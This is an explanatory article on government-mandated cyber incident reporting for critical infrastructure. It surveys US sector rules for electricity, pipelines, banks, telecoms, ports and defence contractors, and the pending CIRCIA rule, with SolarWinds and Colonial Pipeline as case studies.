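# Mandatory cyber incident reporting to governments for critical infrastructure

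## What is mandatory cyber incident reporting, and why did governments make it compulsory?

Mandatory cyber incident reporting legally requires organisations that run essential services, such as power grids, pipelines, banks and telecoms networks, to tell a government authority when they suffer a serious cyber incident. The rules usually set a deadline of hours or days and list the facts the report must contain. The European Union adopted this requirement for telecoms companies in 2009 and for a wider range of services in 2016. The United States introduced requirements sector by sector, then passed a general law in 2022 that still needs a detailed rule before it can take effect.

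Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health. Each country draws up its own list. The US list has sixteen sectors. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, a report by Congress's auditors, describes them as sectors whose assets, systems and networks provide essential services. The operator is the organisation that runs such a service and must report incidents. It is called a "covered entity" in US law and an "essential or important entity" in EU law. The authority that receives the report may be a sector regulator, a national cybersecurity agency or, in EU countries, a computer security incident response team (CSIRT). In the United States it is increasingly the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

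A cyber incident is an event that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or data. This means that somebody reads what they should not, alters it, or makes it unusable. Large organisations have small incidents all the time, so every regime sets a threshold that an incident must meet to be a reportable incident.

### From the victim to other operators

Suppose a pipeline company finds that its network has ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. Under a 2022 US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), the company would have to report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of when it reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. If it paid the ransom, it would have to report the payment within 24 hours. These first reports can be incomplete,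 because the company must send updates as it learns more, until it tells CISA that the incident is over.

Under the same code, CISA must then review the report immediately and determine whether the incident is part of an ongoing threat. If it is, analysts look for "threat indicators", technical traces such as the address of a server the attackers used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. They remove anything that would identify the victim and send the indicators, with advice on defences, to others who might be attacked next. A second pipeline company can then search its logs for that server address and block it without learning who was hit first.

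CISA must make each report available to the agencies responsible for the sector within 24 hours, and any federal agency that receives an incident report from another source must send it to CISA within the same period. CISA must also publish a quarterly summary of what the reports show and brief congressional leaders monthly.

Most operators are still waiting for this system to start. Federal civilian agencies already have to report incidents to CISA within an hour of discovering them. CISA's 2024 draft rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, lists several other groups that must report to it, including certain pipeline, rail, aviation and electricity companies covered by other rules. Mascellino (2026) therefore goes too far in writing, in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, that only federal civilian agencies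 have to report for now.

### What governments want the reports for

The most immediate purpose is to help the victim. The authority can send specialists or share what it learned from an earlier attack by the same group, but this only works if the report arrives while the operator is still responding to the incident.

Reports also let the authority warn other organizations. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official quoted by Mascellino, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection." The usefulness of a warning depends largely on its technical detail and hardly at all on the victim's name. If a company reports only that it has ransomware, other organizations have nothing to search for.

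Governments need many reports to build a national picture of cyber threats. A water company that suffers an intrusion cannot tell whether it was the target of a lone criminal or one of thirty water companies hit in the same campaign. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators in 2021 that threat intelligence is "always about connecting dots", a remark that CISA used to justify asking for a large number of reports. The agency also said that estimates of how common or costly incidents are have often relied on convenience samples, meaning whichever victims were easy to reach, and that these cannot safely be generalised. Many companies replied that too many reports would bury the important ones. CISA answered that it could manage large volumes with the right technology and procedures, and that it worried more about receiving too few. Its prediction about managing the volume cannot be tested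 until the general rule takes effect.

The last purpose is to supervise the operator. A bank regulator that learns of an attack can act before trouble at one bank spreads through the financial system, and can also ask whether the bank had looked after its systems properly. But an operator that expects its report to open an investigation has a reason to report as little and as late as it can, which makes the report less useful for every other purpose. To avoid this, the proposed CIRCIA rule would bar regulators from basing an investigation on a CIRCIA report or using one as evidence in enforcement proceedings, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA proposes sweeping cyber incident reporting for U.S. companies*. Congress still wanted the reports to help the police catch attackers.

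The purpose of a reporting rule explains much of its design. CISA found that US rules concerned with national or economic security tend to set shorter deadlines than privacy rules and almost always require reports to go to a federal body.

### Duties that look similar

News coverage often confuses incident reporting with other legal duties that can arise from the same attack. One is breach notification, which means telling people that someone has taken their personal data. All fifty US states require this for at least some incidents. The two duties only partly overlap, because attackers can stop a pipeline without accessing customer records, and the theft of a million records from a clothing shop doesn't endanger any essential service.

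The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has a separate rule for informing investors. It requires listed companies to publicly disclose incidents that would matter to a shareholder. Atlantic Council's *Who's afraid of the SEC* welcomed the plan for this rule because it would give the public standardised data about incidents. Reports to CISA, by contrast, are largely confidential, and the public eventually sees an anonymous summary.

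An incident report describes something that has happened to a particular operator, whether or not a software flaw played a part. It differs from a vulnerability report, which describes a flaw in a product. Years may pass before anyone exploits the flaw, and the person who reports it is often a researcher with no connection to any victim.

Voluntary threat sharing is the practice closest to mandatory reporting, since the same technical traces may pass along the same channels. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offered companies protection from liability if they shared such information with the government, but it did not require them to report incidents or ransom payments. According to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*, Congress intended CIRCIA partly to fill that gap.

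### Why voluntary reporting falls short

On the second day of the attack, the pipeline company's staff are still trying to restore the system, and writing a report takes time from that work. The company's lawyers worry that the report will surface in a lawsuit, and its managers worry about the press. The company bears these burdens alone, while most of the benefit goes to the operators who block the attack because of the warning, the software maker who fixes the flaw, and the customers of both. Economists call such an effect on others an externality. Even without any ill will, a company that weighs only its own interest will report less often than would be best for operators as a whole.

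Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company FireEye, told senators that a victim does not know on the first day what it has lost, so it cannot yet judge its legal exposure. In the exchange that CRN's *10 Boldest Statements From The SolarWinds Senate Hearing* reproduces, he proposed that victims share technical intelligence quickly and in confidence, then make legally required disclosures once they know the facts. Senator Mark Warner was willing to offer some liability protection, but not enough to excuse a company that had neglected basic security.

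Not everyone accepts that an externality justifies compulsory reporting. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a pro-market research centre, calls it "a colossal error" to infer a market failure from an externality alone, and warns that naive regulation may do more harm than good. The paper is right about the inference. Victims have selfish reasons to call the authorities, since they may get free help and occasionally their money back. Security companies also carry knowledge from one client to the next. FireEye alone responded to more than 1,000 breaches in 2020, which must have given it a view of the threat that few public bodies could match.

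The case for a legal duty therefore has to rest on evidence that voluntary reporting misses important information and that a duty would capture it at an acceptable cost. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cost $2.6 billion over eleven years, with industry bearing a little more than half. It described the benefits but did not estimate their total dollar value. American lawmakers relied mainly on two incidents as evidence of what voluntary reporting misses.

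### From European telecoms to Colonial Pipeline

Europe moved first, in 2009, when the EU amended its telecoms rules to require companies running public networks to notify their national regulator of any security breach that significantly affected their services. The 2016 directive on the security of network and information systems (NIS) applied the same idea to energy, transport, banking, health care, drinking water and digital infrastructure.

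The United States had many reporting rules by then, but before CIRCIA no federal agency was responsible for combining the results. CISA counted more than three dozen federal requirements in force in 2024, most of which applied to one industry or one type of company. Senators Susan Collins and Joe Lieberman introduced a cybersecurity bill in 2012 that would have made reporting compulsory for critical infrastructure, according to Warner, as quoted by the Office of Senator Collins, but it did not become law.

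Thousands of organisations used SolarWinds' Orion software to manage their networks. Hackers working for a foreign state, widely believed to be Russia, broke into the company and tampered with the process that turns its source code into a finished product. They tested this with harmless code in October 2019. From March 2020, official Orion updates contained a hidden way into customers' systems. Up to 18,000 customers installed these updates, and the hackers exploited a much smaller number, including about 100 companies and several federal agencies.

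No government body noticed the SolarWinds hack. The security firm FireEye found it because the hackers had broken into FireEye too. Kevin Mandia, its chief executive, told the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that almost 100 investigators followed every lead until the only one left was a SolarWinds server, which they took apart. FireEye went public in December 2020, although no law required it to. In its written answers to the committee, *Questions for Kevin Mandia, Chief Executive Officer, FireEye, Inc* (2021), the company said it knew of no general duty on security firms to share threat information with the government. Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, wondered whether the country would "still be in the dark" if FireEye had kept quiet. Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, asked who had a complete view of what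 the hackers had done.

SolarWinds is a weaker argument for compulsory reporting than it first appears, because for most of 2020 the victims did not know they had been breached and so could not have reported it. The argument is stronger for the months afterwards. Roll Call's *Lawmakers urge breach notification law in wake of Russia SolarWinds hack* (2021) noted that, in late February 2021, several likely victims had still not revealed whether the hackers had breached them. A duty to report could have made them disclose this.

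The attack on Colonial Pipeline gave lawmakers a simpler example. The company carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, it discovered that a criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted its office computers, apparently after getting in through an old remote-access account. Colonial shut down the pipeline to keep the attack from spreading to the equipment that runs it. Drivers panicked and bought fuel, and many filling stations ran out. The company paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins.

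Colonial contacted federal authorities within hours, but the FBI, not the company, brought in CISA. Four days after the attack, CISA still lacked the technical information it needed to tell other companies how to spot the same ransomware, according to Breaking Defense's *CISA lacks key data on Colonial hack* (2021). Brandon Wales, the agency's acting director, told Senator Rob Portman that Colonial would not have called CISA if the FBI had not.

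Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, rejected this a month later. "If the FBI had not called [CISA], we would have," he testified, according to Breaking Defense's *Pipeline CEO defends company's cyber info sharing* (2021). Nobody can know whether the company would have done so. Wales was also milder about the delay than the headlines suggested. Utility Dive reported that CISA had heard from the FBI "fairly quickly", and that Wales found the wait for technical detail unsurprising so early in an investigation. A 72-hour deadline would have expired the day before Wales testified, but Colonial could have reported only what it knew by then. The firmer lesson is that the agency responsible for warning other pipelines depended on whom the victim chose to call and whether that office passed the message on. Portman made much the same point in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs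 Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of the June 2021 hearing, when he said that CISA could not share information it had not received.

The government first ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to CISA, and Congress then worked on a rule for all critical infrastructure. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made this more urgent because officials feared the war would lead to attacks on American infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). President Biden signed CIRCIA on 15 March 2022. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still pending there on 10 November, according to Mascellino.

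## What must US energy, pipeline, banking and telecoms companies already report?

Until CIRCIA takes effect, American operators report mainly under rules written by each sector's regulator. Some of these rules originally had little to do with hacking. The Department of Energy's emergency form is based on a 1974 energy law, and the telecoms outage rules treat a cyberattack and a severed cable alike. Regulators wrote other rules after a particular attack. A company's reporting duties therefore depend heavily on its industry, even when the same intruder uses the same malware.

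### Electricity

In July 2026 GAO counted nineteen federal cybersecurity regulations for the energy sector. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, says only two of them require incident reports, the grid reliability standard CIP-008 and the Department of Energy's form DOE-417.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body, writes the CIP-008 standard, and approval by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes it binding. The standard applies to the companies that own and run the high-voltage grid, including large power stations and the control centres that balance supply and demand. It covers only the computer systems that NERC's rules rate as having a high or medium impact on the grid, along with the systems that control access to them, so a company with no such systems is exempt.

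A company must report within one hour of determining that an attacker has compromised or disrupted one of these systems. If the attacker tried and failed, the company has until the end of the next calendar day. Both kinds of report go to CISA and to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which NERC runs for the industry. The first notice needs to cover only the effect on operations, the method of attack and how far the attacker got, so far as the company knows them. The company must send updates within seven days of learning something new.

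The one-hour deadline is less strict than it sounds, because it runs from the company's own determination that an incident is reportable, and the standard sets no limit on how long that determination may take. Each company also writes its own criteria for what counts as an attempt, so two utilities can see the same probe but only one report it. Some discretion is unavoidable, since anything connected to the internet is constantly probed.

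Companies previously had to report only incidents that had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks", and none reported any in 2015 or 2016. FERC had the duty widened to include attempts because it thought this threshold might understate the threat, and because utilities' reports to the Department of Energy didn't match what NERC was receiving. The wider duty has produced few reports so far. NERC counted sixteen in the first four years, according to Ampyx Cyber, and no attacker compromised or disrupted a covered system in any of them. That could mean the most important systems are well defended, or that companies have set their criteria for attempts rather high.

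Federal law allows fines of more than $1.5 million a day for each violation of a reliability standard, though actual penalties are usually far smaller.

In March 2026 FERC approved a new version of the standard as part of a package that lets utilities run grid software on virtual machines, which are software copies of physical computers. The reporting duty hardly changes, and NERC's *CIP-008-7*, the new text before minor corrections, has the same two deadlines. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives a start date of 1 April 2028. The formula in FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) implies 1 July 2028, because it requires a full 24 months after the order took effect in late May 2026. Companies may adopt the new version earlier if they notify the regional body that oversees them.

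The second duty applies to more companies. Electric utilities generally must file DOE-417, including local ones that CIP-008 does not reach, as must grid control centres and some large generators. Commercial nuclear reactors report to their own regulator instead. The Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, as the form is officially titled, has 27 boxes, and most of them describe trouble with the power supply: a sudden loss of 300 megawatts, a system-wide voltage cut, a public appeal to use less electricity. Four boxes concern cyber incidents:

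- An incident that meets NERC's definition of reportable is due within one hour.
- Any other cyber event that interrupts electrical operations is also due within one hour.
- A cyber event that could affect the adequacy or reliability of the power system is due within six hours.
- An attempt on a high- or medium-impact system is due by the end of the next calendar day after the company determines that it was one.

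A final report follows within 72 hours.

The one-hour and six-hour deadlines run from the incident itself. That makes sense for a blackout, which everybody notices at once, but much less for an intruder who has been in the network for a month, because on a literal reading the utility is late before it knows anything is wrong. The form also gives two conflicting deadlines for the final report, 72 hours after the incident in one place and 72 hours after the company detected it in another. The accompanying instructions, the Department of Energy's *DOE-417 Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, allow an operator in the middle of a crisis to telephone first and send the form later. They give a maximum civil penalty of $12,531 a day for each violation.

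A utility can meet both duties with one form, DOE-417. If it ticks two boxes at the end, the Department of Energy emails the form to E-ISAC and CISA, which satisfies CIP-008. But the department takes no responsibility for whether the emails arrive, so a careful utility will check that both were received.

### Pipelines and railways

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, also oversees the security of pipelines and railways. Less than three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack, it ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. It used a security directive, which it can issue immediately without seeking public comment. A year later, TSA extended the deadline to 24 hours, which a Federal Register notice described as the only substantive change in that year's version.

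TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D* (2024) applied to operators of oil, gas and other hazardous liquid pipelines, and of liquefied natural gas facilities, if TSA had told them that their systems were critical. They had to report any unauthorised access to their computer systems, any malicious software they discovered, and any activity that made a system unavailable, whether it involved office computers or the equipment that controls the pipeline. The directive set no minimum level of harm. "Unauthorized access" could even include an employee sharing a password without meaning any harm, and an event counted while the company was still working out whether it was an attack.

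The 24-hour deadline ran from when the operator identified the incident. A company that lacked some of the facts had to report what it had and send the rest within 24 hours of learning it. TSA wanted threat indicators that other pipeline operators could use, along with the company's planned next steps. CISA passed the reports to TSA. The directive does not specify a fine, so TSA relies on its general power to penalise companies that break transport security rules.

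That version expired in May 2025, but the series continues. In May 2026, TSA was still revising the directive's paperwork for pipeline operators (TSA, 2026).

Railways were the next to get reporting rules. TSA's *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements surface transportation* (2021) set out directives for higher-risk freight railways, passenger railways and urban rail systems, with a 24-hour deadline. TSA had planned a 12-hour deadline but extended it after companies objected, according to Potomac Officers Club's *TSA Issues Security Rules for Higher Risk Surface Transportation Entities*. TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review* (2026), a September notice on railways and buses, extends the railways' deadline to 72 hours after they identify an incident, the same length of time as CIRCIA. The notice does not cover pipelines.

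Since October 2025 TSA has also recommended that surface transport operators not covered by its directives telephone its operations centre within 12 hours of discovering a significant incident. This voluntary deadline is shorter than the mandatory one for the riskiest railways to report to CISA, which is odd even though the call is meant to alert TSA and the report to give CISA information to analyse.

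Directives are poorly suited to a lasting duty because they lapse unless TSA renews them, and companies get little say before they take effect. In November 2024, TSA (2024) proposed a permanent regulation. It would require higher-risk pipeline and rail operators to maintain a full programme for managing cyber risk, and would extend incident reporting to some bus companies. TSA was still regulating railways by directive in September 2026, so the permanent rule had evidently not replaced the directives.

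### Banks and their suppliers

Since May 2022, American banks have had to notify their main federal regulator of a "notification incident" as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that one has occurred. The three federal regulators that supervise banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, jointly adopted this rule in November 2021.

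A bank must report an event that does actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data, and that has materially disrupted the bank or is reasonably likely to. Disruption counts if the bank cannot serve a material portion of its customers, if it could lose a business line that matters to its revenue or value, or if the failure of an operation would threaten the country's financial stability. The regulators expected only about 150 notifications a year from the entire industry.

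The 36-hour rule can require a bank to report an incident even when nobody has attacked it. The regulators' examples include a failed system upgrade that locks out large numbers of customers, as well as ransomware that encrypts a bank's core systems. The theft of customer records might not trigger the rule if it doesn't disrupt the bank's business, but guidance from 2005 tells banks to inform their regulator of such thefts as soon as possible.

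A bank can notify its regulator by telephone or email, and there is no prescribed form. The regulators wanted early warning that a bank was in difficulty and were willing to wait for the analysis, so the 36-hour deadline is less demanding than it looks. A bank can comply by telling its regulator in two sentences that online payments are down and that it suspects ransomware.

Banks depend on outside companies for payments, data storage and much of their core software, so the rule also covers these suppliers. A supplier must tell each affected bank as soon as possible once it determines that an incident has disrupted its services to the bank for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. The rule doesn't require the supplier to notify the government. Each bank decides whether the disruption is serious enough to report to its regulator and, if it is, has 36 hours from that decision to do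 so. If one large payment processor fails, a regulator may receive reports from dozens of banks.

The rule sets no penalty of its own, but regulators can use their ordinary powers over banks, including formal orders and fines. Credit unions, member-owned lenders with a separate regulator, have a 72-hour deadline. Ampyx Cyber reports that financial companies mentioned it to GAO in July 2026 when they complained about having to describe the same incident to several agencies.

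### Telecoms

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs two reporting systems that can apply to a cyberattack, one designed for network failures and the other for customer privacy.

The outage rules are meant to protect people's ability to make calls, above all to the emergency services, and they apply whatever the cause of the outage. For most networks, the threshold is an outage of at least 30 minutes that potentially affects 900,000 user-minutes (the number of users multiplied by the minutes the outage lasts). A failure that cuts off 30,000 customers for 30 minutes just meets it. Outages that affect emergency call centres have separate tests. A traditional or mobile phone company must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering the outage, file a fuller report within 72 hours and send a final one within 30 days. Internet-based phone services generally have 24 hours for the first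 notice.

These rules work well for attacks that disrupt a network but badly for spying that leaves it running. In 2024 investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese state, had broken into several American carriers, collected call records and intercepted some conversations. The phones kept working throughout, so there was no outage to report.

The customer-data rule could apply to part of that case, because it protects records of whom people call and when. The version the FCC adopted in 2007 requires a carrier to notify the FBI and the Secret Service within seven business days of reasonably determining that a breach has occurred. In December 2023 the FCC voted to add itself to the recipients and to extend the rule to accidental disclosures and other personal data, such as social security numbers. It kept the seven-day deadline and said the new reporting provisions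 would take effect only after the White House budget office approved the paperwork. Telecoms companies sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in August 2025 by two votes to one.

In January 2025, the FCC responded to Salt Typhoon by ruling that an existing wiretapping law obliges carriers to secure their networks. It also proposed that they certify their security plans every year. A new majority of commissioners withdrew both in November 2025, which weakened security standards but did not change the reporting duties.

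An attack that steals customer data and brings down the network can fall under both systems. *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that some telecoms companies must send the FCC two reports for a single incident. The FCC can propose fines for breaking either system's rules.

### Ports and ships

The Coast Guard's maritime rule, which took effect in July 2025, is the newest of these requirements. It covers US-flagged ships, offshore platforms and port facilities that must have federal security plans. Their operators must report cyber incidents "without delay" to the National Response Center, a Coast Guard-staffed hotline, but the rule sets no deadline in hours.

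The Coast Guard's threshold closely follows a model definition that the Department of Homeland Security recommended for all federal agencies in 2023. According to the Wiley alert, the model covers incidents that cause, or could reasonably cause, a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, serious disruption to the business, exposure of many people's personal data, or potential disruption to other critical infrastructure. The Coast Guard added incidents that could lead to a wider transport security emergency. The other regulators mostly wrote their rules before this model existed.

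### Why the sectors diverged

Each regulator asks for the information it needs to do its own job. FERC and NERC are responsible for keeping the grid running, so their standard covers the computers that could bring it down but not billing systems. The Department of Energy needs to know quickly where power is failing. Bank regulators are concerned with whether a bank can keep serving its customers, and the FCC with whether calls connect. TSA wrote its first directive just after the Colonial Pipeline attack, which probably explains why the directive covers office computers too.

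The reporting thresholds therefore differ widely, as two hypothetical incidents show. In the first, a company finds ransomware on a few office computers and removes it without any interruption to its service. In the second, a botched software upgrade, with no attacker involved, stops the service for several hours.

| Duty | First report due | Ransomware on a few office computers | Botched upgrade stops the service |
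|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, CIP-008 | 1 hour after determining that an incident is reportable; end of next day for an attempt | Only if the attacker reached or tried to reach grid systems | No |
| Electricity, DOE-417 | 1 or 6 hours after the incident; end of next day for an attempt | Only if it could affect the power supply or was an attempt on grid systems | Yes, if enough power is lost or a control centre goes blind |
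| Pipelines, TSA directive (2024 version) | 24 hours after identifying the incident | Yes | Only while the company suspects an attack |
| Banks, 36-hour rule | 36 hours after determining that the incident is serious enough | Only if serious disruption is likely | Yes, if the disruption is material |
| Telecoms, outage rules | Usually 2 hours after discovering the outage | No | Yes, if the outage is large enough |
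| Telecoms, customer-data rule | 7 business days after determining that a breach occurred | Only if someone accessed customer data | No |

Each of these rules is defensible for its own regulator. A bank supervisor has little use for a report on every infected laptop, and so many reports would overwhelm a reliability body. But the differences make it hard to follow an attacker from one sector to another. Suppose the same criminals put ransomware on office computers at a utility, a pipeline company, a bank and a phone company, and all four caught it early. Under these rules, only the pipeline company would clearly have to report, and CISA could easily mistake a campaign against four industries for a single attack on a pipeline.

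## What must US defence contractors report, and what happens to the reports?

The defence industry is one of the sixteen sectors on the US list of critical infrastructure, but its main reporting duty comes from its contracts with the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) rather than from a regulator. A standard clause in those contracts requires companies to protect certain information and report cyber incidents. The clause applies to a shipbuilder and to a ten-person machine shop that cuts parts from the navy's drawings, but not to a much larger company that makes similar parts only for airlines.

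The clause is 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's purchasing rules. Its first version took effect in November 2013 and covered only technical information with military or space uses. In 2015 the department extended it to other sensitive information and to the entire systems that hold such information, according to GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), an audit of how the department handles cyber incidents. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* notes that a 2026 reorganisation of the department's cybersecurity clauses left this one unchanged.

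### What the clause requires

The current DFARS clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), protects "covered defense information". This is unclassified information that law or government policy requires its holder to safeguard, such as controlled engineering drawings or source code. The clause covers it if the department supplied it and identified it as sensitive, or if the contractor created, received or stored it while doing the work. A company therefore cannot rely on the department's labels alone, as JD Supra warns, and has to work out which of its files count.

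A contractor must report any cyber incident that affects this information or an unclassified system that handles it. Contractors that provide transport or logistics the department has designated as critical to military operations must also report any incident that affects their ability to deliver that support, even if no sensitive file is at risk.

The threshold is low, because an incident includes any action over a computer network with a "potentially adverse effect" on a system or its data. Ransomware on a few office computers would count if one of them held a covered drawing. The attack probably would not count if the company kept its drawings on a separate network that the attackers never touched.

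Suppose the machine shop discovers an intruder on Monday morning. It must look for evidence that the intruder compromised covered information, identify the computers, servers, data and user accounts involved, and check other parts of the network that the intruder may have reached. By Thursday morning, 72 hours after discovery, it must also report through DIBNet, the department's online portal. It needs an approved digital certificate to report, and if it doesn't already have one, it will have to get one within those 72 hours.

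The shop has further duties after it reports. If it isolates any malicious software, it must send a copy to the Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center (DC3), and must not send it to the contracting officer, the official who manages its contract. It must keep images (exact copies) of the affected systems and relevant recordings of network traffic for at least 90 days after reporting, so that the department can decide whether it wants them. If the department asks for more information or equipment for forensic analysis, the shop must provide access. These duties go much further than the two-sentence notice that can satisfy a bank regulator.

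The reporting rules also cover subcontractors, which may never have dealt with the Department of Defense directly. A contractor must include the reporting clause in any subcontract that involves covered information or critical support, and the subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. A subcontractor reports straight to the department and gives the company above it only the report's number. That company learns of the incident but not necessarily its details, so the subcontractor doesn't have to describe its weaknesses to a business partner. Contractors that keep covered information with a cloud provider must make sure the provider follows the same reporting and preservation rules.

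### How a contract differs from a regulation

The Defense Department is a contractor's customer, so its ordinary remedies for a late report are to terminate the contract, suspend the company or bar it from future government work. These can hurt a company more than the fine a regulator could usually impose, but they also hurt the department if it needs what the company supplies. The decision starts with the contracting officer, whose main job is to get the goods delivered. DC3 officials told GAO that they had no authority to enforce the 72-hour deadline themselves.

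The False Claims Act adds a heavier penalty by letting the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. The DFARS clause that requires incident reports also requires contractors to meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard whose second revision has 110 requirements. A company that takes the department's money while falsely certifying that it meets them risks liability under the act. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) describes such certifications as a frequent basis for investigations and settlements. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that the government has increasingly used the act against contractors with weak cybersecurity since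 2022.

A late report is not in itself a false claim, but an honest report, followed by a forensic examination, may reveal that the contractor's earlier certification was false. The clause has no equivalent of the proposed CIRCIA rule's limits on enforcement use. The department must guard against unauthorised release of information that identifies the company or exposes its trade secrets, but it may share that information with criminal investigators. It may use the report itself for any lawful government purpose, subject to limits in other laws.

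The department had planned to rely less on contractors' own claims about their security. From 10 November 2026, the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme would have required outside assessors to certify companies that handle sensitive information. According to Mayer Brown, the department suspended that phase on 13 July and ordered a 60-day review, citing the cost and a shortage of assessors. Companies must still assess themselves, and a contracting memo from the Department of War (2026) keeps the security requirements of the reporting clause in force. Without outside assessors, the government will depend more on the threat of liability under the False Claims Act.

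### What the Cyber Crime Center does with a report

DC3 received 1,575 mandatory reports between September 2015, when the wider duty began, and the end of 2021. Some of these were follow-ups, so they described 1,443 separate incidents, or about nineteen a month. Companies also sent 4,371 voluntary reports of activity that fell below the threshold. These voluntary reports do not show that companies would have reported serious incidents without a duty, since minor ones are much less embarrassing.

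DC3 files each mandatory report on the department's network for secret information, where other military and intelligence staff can read it, and sends a copy to the agency that oversees the security of defence companies. Its analysts contact companies to fill gaps in their reports. If an incident is serious enough, DC3 must alert designated senior officials within three business days. The criteria include a significant loss of sensitive information from a contractor, a significant loss of service members' personal data, and a new method of attack. DC3 also compiles an annual report on thefts of data.

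GAO found that DC3 followed this procedure. GAO checked whether the right people in the department received the information, not whether the reports helped another contractor to block an attack. The clause does allow the department to share what it learns with organisations that the same threat could affect, including companies in its voluntary programme for sharing threat information.

### Late reports and missing answers

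The centre depended on companies' reports, which often came late. From a random sample of 168 incidents, GAO estimated that companies had reported 51 percent of incidents more than four days after discovery, and 20 percent more than twenty days after. The margin of error was at most eight percentage points. Because the records lacked exact times, auditors counted reports as late only after four days, not three, so the true share of late reports was probably a little higher.

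Many reports also lacked the facts that DC3 most needed. In an estimated 55 percent of cases the company did not know whether the attack had succeeded, and in 21 percent it did not know whether the attack had affected covered information. About 20 percent of reports did not clearly identify the military programmes or systems involved.

DC3 officials said it was unrealistic to expect companies to have every answer within three days. The contractors GAO interviewed, including Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton, thought three days was reasonable only for a limited first report. Companies could add missing information later, and GAO judged completeness by the latest report on each incident, but GAO estimated that only 11 percent of the incidents had a follow-up report. DC3 officials said that complete information generally mattered more to them than speed, but the clause sets a firm deadline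 only for the first report and does not expressly require a follow-up.

Companies also disagreed about when discovery happens. Some counted only from when an internal review confirmed the incident, which could delay the report by several weeks. According to DC3 officials, several defence contractors found the malicious code from the SolarWinds hack in their systems but did not report it, because they had not seen it run or seen any data leave. That seems a lenient reading of a clause that covers "potentially adverse" effects, at least where the code was on a covered system. These unreported cases also weaken the argument for mandatory reporting that American lawmakers based on SolarWinds, because the contractors already had a legal duty to report.

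The department handled its own incidents little better. It had logged more than 12,000 since 2015, but its database required users to complete only 13 of the 46 fields that its manual called for. GAO examined 30 intrusions and attempts to overwhelm systems that each required a special report for commanders, and 29 of them had none. The teams that monitored contractors' connections to military networks also recorded incidents there without telling DC3.

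GAO made six recommendations and had closed four of them as implemented by 2025. The two that remained open concerned the department's own incident database and its guidance on critical incidents. DC3 now briefs other parts of the department, including Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, on contractors' reports at twice-weekly meetings. GAO says the department has also briefed contractors on reporting since May 2023 and offers eligible companies free security services, to encourage fuller and faster reports. None of this shows that reports now arrive on time. DC3 officials had complained that the clause was not explicit enough about what counts as an incident or as discovery, and the 2024 version still does not define "discovery".

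### Extending the duty to civilian contractors

Most of the information that the defence clause protects falls into a wider category called controlled unclassified information (CUI), which agencies must safeguard although it is not secret. CUI includes social security numbers, export-controlled designs and details of weaknesses in critical infrastructure. President Obama ordered a single system for such information in 2010 because agencies were using many different labels and rules. The Defense Department applies that system through its reporting clause (Federal Register, 2025). The Department of Homeland Security adopted a rule for its own contractors (Federal Register, 2023), but many companies that work for other civilian agencies have had no comparable duty.

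The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes purchasing rules for the whole government, proposed in January 2025 to close this gap. Its proposal would have required contractors to report even suspected incidents within eight hours. After companies objected, the council published a less strict version on 23 June 2026. That version was still a proposal in early October, when procurement lawyers told Starks that the council could issue the final rule by the end of the year and would probably do so before President Trump's term ends.

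*FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, details the new proposal, which borrows heavily from the defence clause with some changes.

| | Defence clause | Proposed government-wide rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Actual or potential harm to a covered system or its information | Unauthorised disclosure, improper alteration or destruction of CUI, or unauthorised access to the system that holds it |
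| First report | 72 hours after discovery | 72 hours after discovery |
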